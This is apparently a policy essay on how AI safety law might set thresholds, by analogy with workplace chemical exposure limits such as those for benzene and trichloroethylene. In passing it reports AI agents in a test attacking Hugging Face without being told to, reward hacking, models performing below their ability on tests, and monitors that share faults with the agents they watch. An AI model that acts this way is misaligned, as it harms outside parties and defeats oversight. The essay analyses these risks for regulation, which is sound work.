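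Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He fitted the Epoch index scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their release dates and the loss of their underlying pretrained models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75) would have continued under a cap. Halving the pace would still be a large effect for such a simple rule, but Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily carries over to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap made companies put all their effort into other methods.

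Kaplan also worries about gaming. A developer can change a model's measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. In an extreme case from Larsen and colleagues, a model never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones, such as training on data that worsens a model's predictions in a way that is hard to undo. An employer can tamper with a benzene sample but can't make the air itself give a false reading.

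The third objection is that companies that could no longer improve pretraining under a cap would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can find ways to earn them that its developer never intended, and a smaller pretrained model with more reinforcement learning would still comply with the cap. Limiting the wrong quantity could therefore make the permitted models more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods during a cap without using them. Capability might then jump when the cap ended or somebody broke it. A benzene limit is different, because the benzene an employer has kept out of the air doesn't come back all at once when the rule changes.

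Kaplan concedes that loss is "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own curve in reply. Pachocki acknowledges in his essay that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, is hard to compare between companies and has no known floor, and his proposed limits would also use other measurements. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple cap, provided a reasonable third party decides who has complied. The two companies disagree more about how heavily a limit can rely on loss than about whether to measure it.

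### Test scores and described capabilities

A regulator could measure a model's performance instead of the inputs to its training. The Epoch index, for instance, correctly ranks o3 above GPT-4.5. But the index measures general ability, and the law is meant to address particular dangers. A model might gain ten points by improving at mathematics and history while its knowledge of pathogens stayed the same.

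The capability thresholds in company frameworks are closer to harm. If the threshold is a model's ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the danger of crossing it needs no further explanation. In this respect, capability is an even better quantity to limit than chemical concentration, which we can connect to harm only through what toxicologists have learned about its effects.

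Capability is hard to measure. "Substantial help" has no unit. One company may test for it with multiple-choice questions and another with volunteers at a laboratory bench, and both may reasonably conclude that their models don't provide it. The tests can also give wrong results, for instance if a model performs below its ability. Kaplan, whose company has argued for measuring capability, proposes combining three measures: a general index that reflects later training, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures. None of the three measures yet has anything like the agreed laboratory methods that hygienists use to measure solvents.

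### Capability does not belong to the model alone

Even with better tests, the deepest difference between chemicals and AI models would remain. Toluene's toxicity is a property of toluene itself, but what people call a model's capability also depends on the tools the model can use, the person directing it, the computing available while it runs, and any safeguards around it. Changing any of these changes the capability, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

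Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of computer system on 2 percent of attempts. A test that gives it one attempt will usually record a failure. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance of success in each. With 100 attempts and p = 0.02, this comes to about 87 percent. The same model is nearly harmless or quite dangerous depending on how many attempts its user can afford. The calculation does not apply equally to every hazard. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so trying again is cheap. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether the model's advice was any good. A bigger computing budget may therefore raise the danger much more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

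What a model can do also depends on the tools connected to it and the person using it. A language model that can only write text may be able to carry out an attack once someone connects it to a program that runs its commands, reads the results and keeps notes for the next step. Ansari argues that the capability then lies as much in the surrounding software as in the model. A skilled user can also do more with a model than a novice can, although the novice may gain more relative to what they could do alone.

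A test result is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do elsewhere, because it describes the model with one laboratory's tools and budget. A model may also cross a threshold without being changed, because someone else has written better software around it or the price of computing has fallen. It may be unclear who should be responsible when this happens. An employer controls the air in a factory, but the ability of an AI system can depend on its developer, the company that offers it to customers, whoever fine-tunes it and the customer who types the instructions.

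The harm from a chemical can also depend on more than the chemical itself. A smoker who breathes asbestos runs a much higher risk of lung cancer than a non-smoker who breathes the same amount. But smoking doesn't change how much asbestos is in the air, and researchers can measure the combined effect and expect it to be the same next year. With AI, the parts that change the result are themselves products that improve from month to month.

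A regulator could write the test conditions into the threshold. For example, a rule might apply to any model that can complete a described attack with standard hacking tools and $10,000 of computing. This would make the quantity more uniform, much as OSHA's eight-hour average fixes a period of time. But the result would be meaningful only for those conditions, and a real attacker might spend $100,000. Someone would also have to decide when to update the list of standard tools.

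### Access, copies and released weights

PELs limit exposure, and one similar quantity for AI is access, meaning how many people can use a model and what they may ask it to do. EU law already lets the Commission consider the number of users when it assesses whether a model poses systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. Another similar quantity is the number of copies that run at once. Hundreds of copies can search for weaknesses far faster than one, and California alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

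Counting users works better for some harms than for others. If a chatbot gives slightly bad medical advice, the total harm rises roughly with the number of people who ask, just as leukaemia cases rise with the number of workers exposed to benzene. But a biological attack might need only one malicious user with access, and some powerful models have no outside users. Anthropic has not released the system with the lowest loss on its published curve, but uses it internally. Under a threshold based on customers, that system's exposure would be zero, although Anthropic's staff may be using it for the research that worries both Kaplan and Pachocki.

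Publishing a model's weights, the values it learned in training, changes exposure more than anything else a developer can do. While the weights stay on the company's servers, the company can monitor use, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. After publication, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the weights and train away the model's refusals. *Beyond Training* examined 20 ways of governing AI at the point of use and found that 15 already had some technical basis in commercial products. However, they mostly rely on a cooperative company between the model and the user, and fine-tuning defeats the controls built into the model. A factory can improve its ventilation after a bad reading, but a developer has no comparable way to reduce access to weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule about exposure would therefore have to apply before publication.

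Risk depends on both a model's capability and who can access it, so a rule could account for both by setting a stricter capability threshold for models with open weights than for models that only vetted customers can use. Such a rule would be closer to a permissible exposure limit (PEL) than a threshold based on capability alone would be.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the few companies that develop the most powerful AI, which avoids having to choose a model-level quantity. They suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties covering its conduct as a whole, including its security and its internal use of any of its models.

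The new evidence on compute makes this more attractive. If an efficient company can train a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the size of one training run is a poor guide to whether the company is at the frontier. Its total spending on staff, experiments and failed attempts is harder to shrink, and accountants already know how to check it. A large company could not escape the rules by distilling a model or splitting up its training. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly take this approach by testing revenue, but a company must also cross the compute threshold, so a rich company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under either.

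Regulating companies by how much they spend also leaves gaps. A small firm that fine-tunes a published model for hacking would spend far too little to be covered, as would a criminal group that stole the weights of a better model. Spending is a good measure for choosing whom to supervise, but it is a poor guide to what precautions they should take. A company required to take "appropriate" precautions still has to measure each model to work out whether it needs tight security or almost none.

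### A crude trigger and a direct test

Regulators can use a crude but easily measured quantity to decide which models must be examined, and a direct test of dangerous capabilities to decide which precautions those models need. OSHA's lead standard already works like this. It starts with lead in the air, which is convenient to measure. If the air in a workplace exceeds the action level for more than 30 days a year, the employer must offer the workers blood tests, which measure something closer to the harm. The employer must then move any worker whose blood contains too much lead away from the exposure, even if the air is within the legal limit.

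To prevent catastrophic releases, OSHA regulates by the weight of a chemical on site instead of its concentration. Its 1992 process safety rule applies to sites that hold more than a set weight of certain chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. The threshold identifies sites where a failure could be very bad, though it doesn't measure how likely a failure is. Operators of those sites must analyse what might go wrong and take precautions. AI law uses training compute in a similar way, and the process safety rule may be a better model for compute thresholds than any PEL.

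The EU's system is partly of this kind. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can try to show that it lacks the capabilities the law presumes, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds. The California and New York laws have no equivalent, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is exempt from the duties however well it performs on a test.

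Once a trigger decides only who must run tests, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because the dangerous model goes untested while the harmless one only costs its developer some unnecessary testing. The trigger should therefore be low, which favours 10²⁵ over 10²⁶, at least if the first round of tests is cheap enough for smaller developers. It could also combine several measures, so that a model needs testing if its training compute, its pretraining loss or its developer's spending crosses a threshold. Evading all three would be much harder than evading one. Loss is more useful as a trigger than as a cap, because a low loss is good evidence that a model can do a lot, and the other measures can catch models that became capable through later training.

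The result of the second stage again depends on tools, users and budgets. A finding that a model is below a threshold holds only for the conditions of the test, so the developer would have to record those conditions and test again when they change materially. Such changes include giving the model new tools, a fall in computing prices that means a thousand attempts cost what a hundred used to, and a plan to publish the weights.

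## Setting the number from evidence of harm

After choosing a quantity, a regulator has to decide how much of it is too much. Toxicologists have a standard method for turning studies of sick workers and laboratory animals into a concentration limit. OSHA adopted its original list of limits from ACGIH, but since 1980 it has had to use some form of this method for each new limit. AI has no comparable method. Companies mostly write capability thresholds by asking experts which abilities would worry them, and lawmakers chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations as rough markers for the largest models of the time.

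### The four steps of a risk assessment

The outline of the method comes from the Red Book, a 1983 National Research Council report that Bogen wants AI policy to follow. Assessors identify the hazard, work out how harm changes with dose, estimate people's exposure, and combine the results to describe the risk.

Identifying the hazard means establishing whether a substance causes harm, and what kind. OSHA considers studies that found no harm as well as those that did, and gives more weight to better studies. It generally prefers good studies of people to experiments on animals, and when it has to rely on animal experiments, it checks that the illness could also occur in humans.

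The next step is to find the dose-response relationship. Suppose toxicologists expose four groups of 50 rats to 0, 10, 50 and 200 ppm of a solvent and find liver damage in 1, 1, 4 and 20 rats respectively. The no-observed-adverse-effect level is the highest dose at which the damage is not clearly more common than in the unexposed group. The difference between four damaged livers and one could easily be chance, so the level here is 50 ppm. If the groups had 500 rats each and the same rates of damage, the difference at 50 ppm would be clear and the level would drop to 10 ppm. A small study therefore tends to produce a weaker limit than a large one, even though it provides less evidence of safety.

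The benchmark dose largely avoids this problem. Assessors fit a curve to all the results and find the dose d that raises the response by a set amount, often 10 percent:

[P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)] = 0.10,

where P(d) is the proportion of animals harmed at dose d. They then take the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose. A larger study narrows the interval, so better evidence usually earns a higher starting point.

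For harms other than cancer, many agencies, including the EPA, divide the starting point by uncertainty factors. They commonly divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If the lower bound on the benchmark dose were 50 ppm, dividing by 100 would give 0.5 ppm.

Dividing in this way makes most sense if there is a threshold, a dose below which the body copes and nobody falls ill. Some carcinogens may not have one, because they damage DNA and a single altered cell could in principle grow into a tumour. For these, regulators usually assume a linear no-threshold model, in which risk is proportional to dose down to zero. In the example, a straight line from 10 percent at 50 ppm to zero gives a risk of one case per 1,000 workers at 0.5 ppm. The uncertainty factors also gave 0.5 ppm, but under the threshold model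 nobody should fall ill at that dose, while under the linear model one worker in 1,000 does.

Experiments can rarely show which model is right. According to OSHA, the lowest response most studies can detect is 1 to 10 percent, or 10 to 100 cases per 1,000. Regulators usually want to know about risks of one per 1,000 or less, so they have to extend the curve to risks that no study has enough subjects to detect.

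In the exposure step, assessors convert animal doses to human ones and adjust for the working day, for instance by assuming that a worker breathes ten cubic metres of air per shift. They can then characterise the risk. OSHA, for example, estimated that 45 years of exposure to hexavalent chromium at 5 micrograms per cubic metre would cause lung cancer in more than 10 of every 1,000 workers.

### Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it

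OSHA made 5 micrograms the legal limit for hexavalent chromium anyway, because it has to consider what industry can achieve as well as the risk. The Red Book's best-known recommendation was to keep these two judgements apart. Scientists should estimate the risk, and officials who answer to the public should decide whether to accept it, taking account of cost, law and politics. The committee did not want the two groups in separate organisations, since the scientists need to know which decisions their work will inform.

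It also accepted that no assessment is purely scientific. When the data don't settle it, somebody has to choose between a threshold model and a straight-line model, or decide whether a benign tumour in a mouse counts. The committee wanted agencies to write guidelines for such choices in advance, which makes it harder to pick a model based on the number it gives.

### Trichloroethylene at 0.24 parts per million

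California is now using this method for trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent for cleaning grease off metal. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board has proposed cutting its limit from 25 ppm to 0.24 ppm (Occupational Health & Safety, *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE*, 2026). The board opened the proposal for comment on 30 October 2026 and set a hearing for 17 December (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Trichloroethylene*, rulemaking page).

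The existing limit dates from 1988. That year the EPA's science advisers told the agency that TCE could cause cancer in people but had low potency, according to NIOSH's archived record of OSHA's 1989 rulemaking. Scientists have since confirmed that TCE causes cancer in humans. The board took its potency estimate from a 2011 EPA assessment, which put the extra lifetime risk of cancer at about 4 in a million for each microgram of TCE per cubic metre of air that a person breathes continuously.

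A worker at 25 ppm breathes 135,000 micrograms per cubic metre, but only at work. If half of each working day's air is workplace air, and the worker does 250 days a year for 40 years of a 70-year life, the lifetime average is

135,000 × 1/2 × 250/365 × 40/70 ≈ 26,400 micrograms per cubic metre.

Multiplying by 4 in a million gives 0.106, or 106 cancers per 1,000 workers. The board reports the same figure, though it may have used slightly different assumptions. Its target is one case per 1,000, which is also the usual benchmark in federal law. Under a linear model, the concentration has to fall by the same factor as the risk:

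25 / 106 ≈ 0.24 ppm.

The board would also drop two short-term limits, 100 ppm over fifteen minutes and 300 ppm at any time, because a workplace that came near either one would already exceed the proposed limit on average exposure over a shift. Fifteen minutes at 100 ppm followed by clean air for the rest of the shift averages 3.1 ppm, about thirteen times the proposed limit.

The 0.24 ppm figure depends heavily on the choice of model. If risk rose with the square of the dose, halving the concentration would cut the risk to a quarter, and the concentration that causes one case per 1,000 would be 25/√106, or about 2.4 ppm. The figure also depends on which cancers are counted. The EPA started from kidney cancer in a group of French workers and multiplied the risk by about four to allow for liver cancer and lymphoma. Kidney cancer alone would give a limit of about 0.9 ppm. Safe Work Australia's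 *Trichloroethylene* (2020), a draft evaluation, recommended keeping the Australian limit of 10 ppm to protect workers from cancer as well as from damage to the nerves and kidneys.

Other evidence supports a much lower number. In 2011, the EPA set a value of 2 micrograms per cubic metre for the general public, based on harms other than cancer. Adjusted for a working week, that is about 0.001 ppm. *Cancer Screening Levels and Update of the Noncancer Screening Level* (Depa, 2015) adopted the EPA's value for Michigan. The EPA based its value partly on heart malformations in the fetuses of exposed rats (NC Department of Environmental Quality, 2018).

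| Basis for the limit | Eight-hour limit for TCE |
|---|---|
| Harms other than cancer, EPA value adjusted to a working week | about 0.001 ppm |
| Three cancers, linear, one case per 1,000 | 0.24 ppm |
| Kidney cancer only, linear, one case per 1,000 | about 0.9 ppm |
| Three cancers, risk rising with the square of the dose | about 2.4 ppm |
| Australian draft of 2020 | 10 ppm |

The highest number for one of the most thoroughly studied solvents in industry is about 10,000 times the lowest. Most of this spread comes from choices about models and illnesses, and measurement error in the air samples is trivial by comparison.

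The number also depends on how much risk society accepts. In 2012, another Californian agency, OEHHA, used the same EPA assessment to propose a level of 50 micrograms a day by inhalation for the state's cancer warning law, which requires a warning once the risk reaches one extra cancer per 100,000 people. A worker at the proposed workplace limit of 0.24 ppm would inhale about 13,000 micrograms in a shift, 260 times as much. The two agencies agreed on how dangerous TCE is. Most of the difference comes from the risk they accepted, which was one case per 1,000 for the workplace limit and one per 100,000 for the warning law. The rest arises because people do not spend every day of their lives at work.

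The exposure step was the weakest part of the board's case. The board counted 367 businesses that reported using or handling TCE and estimated that they employ 3,582 people. If all of them worked at 25 ppm for a full career, the new limit would prevent 3,582 × 105/1,000 ≈ 376 cancers, which is the board's figure. Few of them can be breathing that much, so the true benefit is probably far smaller. That does not affect the 0.24, which depends only on the risk to a worker exposed at the limit.

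The federal PEL is still 100 ppm (Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry table), more than 400 times California's proposal. The EPA tried to go further than either in December 2024, when it banned all uses of TCE, most of them within a year. It set an interim workplace limit of 0.2 ppm for the uses allowed to continue longer, according to The Synergist's *EPA Finalizes Bans of TCE and PCE* (2025). The ban on other uses has taken effect, but the EPA has postponed the workplace conditions for exempted uses until a court case over the rule ends, and it intends to reconsider the rule (Federal Register, 2026). Two unions that had argued the rule was too weak dropped their challenge in March but stayed in the case to oppose the industry groups (Borst, 2026, *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case*). In September a different appeals court struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride,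 another solvent, along with the finding of risk behind it (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*).

### Trials of how much AI helps people

A human-uplift trial is the closest AI equivalent of a toxicology experiment. Researchers give two groups of people the same difficult task, let only one group use AI, and compare the results. Two biology trials published in February 2026 used models of about the same age but produced very different results.

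Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an eight-week trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience of lab work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

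Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner. It got further through the procedures too, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

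So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The participants were beginners at using AI, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

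Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Ten novices from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical training, worked either with AI or without it throughout. With AI, the novices were 4.2 times as accurate as without it, with a range of 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

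One group of novices was about four times as accurate on written virology questions with AI, while the other was no more likely to finish its laboratory tasks. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Answering hard virology questions relies on knowledge, which a language model can supply, while keeping cells alive also takes practised hands. Choosing between these outcomes is like choosing between kidney cancer and fetal heart defects when setting a limit for TCE. A threshold based on written tests will be much stricter than one based on laboratory work, so someone has to argue which is closer to the feared harm. Laboratory work is closer, though a malicious group could recruit one person with laboratory skills and use the model for the rest.

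Dose is also hard to define for AI models. Within the AI group, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more were more successful at growing cells, which they take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. But people may have used the models more because they were stuck. Model capability would be a better measure of dose than hours of use, but a trial of one generation of models gives only one point on the dose-response curve. Researchers would have to repeat the same eight-week trial with each new generation to learn the curve's shape.

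Cyberattacks call for a different experiment. Growing a virus requires a person in a laboratory, but AI agents with the right tools can carry out a whole break-in by themselves, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A trial that gave hackers access to AI at random and measured how long they took to enter a practice network would still be useful for judging attacks that a criminal directs, but it would miss the danger from agents that need no hacker. Even in biology, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them.

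For agents, testers can instead count successful attacks on a copy of a real network and vary the computing budget. The budget is a true dose, because more attempts bring more successes, and testers can plot the dose-response curve in days. The result has the same weakness as an animal study, because the test subject differs from the population that matters. The curve is accurate for the practice network, but real networks have staff watching them and faults that nobody thought to copy.

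### Threat models and expert estimates

An uplift trial measures one part of the path from a model to a disaster. A threat model sets out the whole path and puts a number on each part. For a biological attack, a simple version is

expected deaths per year = A × p × D,

where A is the number of attempts each year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the average number of deaths if it does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 groups try each year, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and that a success kills 50,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, as in the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues, it would add about 40. The ends of their range would give 26 fewer deaths or 162 more.

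A fuller model would split p into stages, such as acquiring materials, producing the agent and releasing it, and would account for the possibility that AI leads more people to try. Most stages have little data, so assessors ask experts for estimates. In a careful exercise, assessors question the experts separately, show them one another's estimates and reasons, and then let them revise.

The laboratory trial offers a rare chance to check such estimates. Before the results came out, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The researchers had assumed 19 and 40 percent when planning the trial, which was even further off. The forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may still have been right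 about the relative effect of AI, because the trial was too small to rule out the doubling they expected.

An error of this size in one stage is tolerable, but errors multiply. If A, p and D in the example are each off by a factor of three in the same direction, the expected toll could be as low as 4 or as high as 2,700 deaths a year. Threat models are more useful for comparing stages than for estimating the toll. A developer needn't worry much about AI easing a stage that most would-be attackers already manage, but help with the stage that stops nearly everyone could matter a great deal. That conclusion holds over a wide range of values for A and D.

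### What incident reports can show

Toxicologists often learn of a hazard from a cluster of sick workers. The counterpart in AI is the incident report. OpenAI has published a series of cases from 2026 in which its agents misbehaved, and the attack on Hugging Face is the most serious of those known so far. These reports are good evidence that something can happen. The attack showed that agents in a test can attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before July 2026.

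Published cases are much poorer evidence of how often agents misbehave. To turn cases into a rate, an investigator needs to know how many times agents ran with similar tools and freedom, what share of misbehaviour the company's monitoring would catch, and whether the company published everything it caught. Twenty cases would be alarming in a million runs but might be reassuring in a hundred billion. A company that monitors closely and publishes its findings will also seem more dangerous than one that does neither, just as a factory with a good doctor records more occupational disease.

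The rate of large incidents also can't be estimated from small ones in any simple way. Engineers in older industries use near misses to estimate how often each safeguard fails, then calculate the chance that all of them fail together. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 occasions, all three fail together once in a million. But safeguards around AI may share a weakness, for instance if the model that monitors an agent is a copy of the agent. If a shared fault defeats all three once in 1,000 occasions, the real chance of disaster is about a thousand times higher than calculated.

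The absence of disaster is also weak evidence. If no AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, a statistician can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual probability above about 53 percent. Ruling out an annual probability of one in 1,000 this way would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

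### Thresholds stated as a risk

The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in deriving capability thresholds from an explicit risk threshold, and such risk thresholds already exist for rare, large accidents. Britain's safety regulator treats the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated probability is above one in 5,000 a year.

Suppose a government adopted that line for AI-assisted biological attacks. If 200 people a year had the wish and the means to try, the chance that AI turned any one attempt into a success would have to stay below

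(1/5,000) / 200 = 1 in a million.

No uplift trial could confirm this directly. To be 95 percent confident that the success rate was below one in a million, researchers would need about three million participants, and all of them would have to fail. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. Any claim to have met such a threshold would therefore rest on a threat model and expert judgement about most of the stages.

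Current law does not set a full risk threshold. California's SB 53 sets a minimum size for a catastrophe but no minimum probability. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to define their own tiers of risk and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Developers can add numerical estimates of harm but are not required to.

This leaves the developer to do both jobs that the Red Book separated. The company tests the model, estimates the danger, decides whether it is acceptable and earns money if it is. Phrases such as "substantial help" make this worse by mixing the two judgements. If two companies disagree about whether a model has crossed the line, an outsider can't tell whether they measured different abilities or tolerate different risks. A law could leave the estimating to developers and outside auditors and have a public body choose the tolerable risk, even a rough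 one such as one in 1,000 a year for the whole industry. Companies would then have to show their reasoning in terms that others could dispute. This approach risks false precision, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction can support almost any decision, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to use the lower end.

### Extrapolating without an exposed cohort

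Statistics can measure chemical risk because many workers get occupational cancers, mostly independently of one another. If a million workers each have a one in 1,000 chance of cancer from a solvent, about 1,000 will get it, and chance alone would seldom move the total by more than about 60. Epidemiologists can follow a cohort, a group of exposed people, and compare it with a similar group that was not exposed. A single event with a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people has the same expected number of deaths, but 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies, which leaves no deaths from which to estimate the risk. If the event does happen, the evidence comes too late to set a limit that could have prevented it.

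Other AI harms, such as fraud, smaller cyberattacks and bad medical advice, affect many people separately, and researchers could follow users over time as they follow workers. A limit based on observed rates of these harms seems feasible, although the product will usually change during the study. But the categories of harm in AI safety law are mostly catastrophes, so lawmakers can't count victims to set the limits they most want.

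A more basic objection is that nobody has a causal theory connecting test scores to harm, so nobody can say how much ten more points on a virology test would change the probability of an attack. Toxicologists can often trace the steps from a molecule of TCE to a damaged kidney cell, which helps them choose the shape of the dose-response curve. The two uplift trials suggest that even the first link between test scores and harm, from written answers to laboratory results, is weak for novices.

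Defenders of thresholds can reply that uncertainty by itself doesn't rule out a limit, and they are right. OSHA has set limits using studies of animals given doses far above any found in a factory. California's figure for TCE assumes a straight-line relationship across a hundredfold range in concentration, and assuming a squared relationship instead would change the limit by a factor of ten. Regulators acted because waiting for proof of harm at low doses would have meant waiting for workers to die. But the reply is less persuasive for AI, where the uncertainty is of a different kind. The TCE estimate extrapolates from people who breathed a lot and fell ill to people who breathe less of the same substance. An AI threshold would have to extrapolate from a test to a kind of disaster that has not happened, and no dose-response curve can connect the two.

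OSHA has considered a way to avoid some of the extrapolation. It would compare the lowest dose known to cause harm with the lowest level that industry can achieve, a ratio it calls the margin of exposure. When the two are close, the risk at the achievable level is plainly significant, and OSHA would need an elaborate model of low doses only when the margin is large.

Developers could make a similar comparison, using as the known point a level of help that experts agree is dangerous, such as a skilled virologist tutoring a novice. Researchers could measure this by adding a third group, with a human tutor, to the same laboratory trial. If novices with AI did nearly as well as novices with the tutor, the developer would need strong safeguards, regardless of the estimated annual probability of an attack. If they did far worse, even after applying an uncertainty factor for more skilled users and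 incomplete elicitation, the developer could hold off on them. Toxicologists chose their factors of ten partly by convention and later checked them against data on many chemicals. An AI factor would begin as a guess, and it would also have to cover improvements in models between trials.

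## Defending the limit in law

A guess can be a sensible basis for a limit and still lose in court. Those affected by a new PEL can challenge it in a federal appeals court before OSHA starts to enforce it. Trade associations and unions have often done so at the same time, one side calling the limit too strict and the other too weak. By OSHA's summary of the case law, a limit has to pass five tests:

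- It must substantially reduce a significant risk of material harm.
- The technology to meet it must exist already or be something industry can reasonably develop.
- It must not threaten the industry's long-term profitability or substantially change its competitive structure.
- It must reduce the risk as far as is feasible.
- Substantial evidence must support it, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, and OSHA must justify any departure from its earlier practice.

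The 1970 Act mentions feasibility without defining it and does not mention significant risk. Courts supplied most of the detail on both in three cases, about benzene, cotton dust and lead.

### Benzene and significant risk

OSHA's 1971 limit for benzene, 10 ppm, was meant to prevent blood disorders. The case for a lower limit came largely from two Ohio factories that made a rubber-based film. NIOSH found seven deaths from leukaemia among 748 workers there, when about 1.4 would have been expected. Its first report wrongly suggested that these workers had breathed no more than 15 ppm. The report relied on a 1946 inspection that found the air "safe", but the safe level in 1946 was 100 ppm, and a later survey of one factory found up to 1,000 ppm in places. OSHA eventually conceded that it could not link the extra deaths to any particular concentration.

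By then OSHA had tried to cut the limit to 1 ppm with an emergency rule, but a court blocked it two days before it was due to take effect. OSHA then proposed the same number as a permanent rule. It asked the public only whether 1 ppm was the lowest level industry could achieve, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. Its policy for any carcinogen was to assume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as feasible. NIOSH had chosen 1 ppm for reasons that had little to do with leukaemia. It first picked the number for another chemical, vinyl chloride, because simple instruments could detect little less, and it feared that a lower limit for benzene would make employers remove benzene that was already in the outdoor air.

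OSHA issued the benzene rule in 1978. It expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. The first-year cost was $1,390 per worker in rubber factories but $82,000 per worker in the refineries that produced benzene. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the estimate and said the data did not allow a precise one.

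In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court set aside OSHA's benzene rule by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, had said at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," according to the law review article *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*. The Occupational Safety and Health Act defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make workplaces safe. Stevens reasoned that safe does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit of 10 ppm, and that a new limit would reduce it. It had good evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at high concentrations but had made no finding of significant risk at 10 ppm. Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant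 risk was more likely than not.

Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2 percent benzene had a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well want to do something about it. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers, over 45 years of exposure, as clearly significant. It has also suggested that a risk close to six in a million could count, but in practice it has relied on the one in 1,000 figure.

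OSHA might have met this test using its opponents' numbers. Two deaths every six years is 15 deaths in 45 years, or 0.5 per 1,000 among the roughly 30,000 workers the witness had in mind. That is half the later benchmark, but it is an average over people who mostly breathed far less than the law allowed. In one group of 496 petrochemical workers, only seven were exposed to more than 5 ppm. The benchmark applies to someone who spends a career at the full 10 ppm, whose risk would have been several times the average. OSHA did the risk assessment after losing and adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

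### Cotton dust, lead and feasibility

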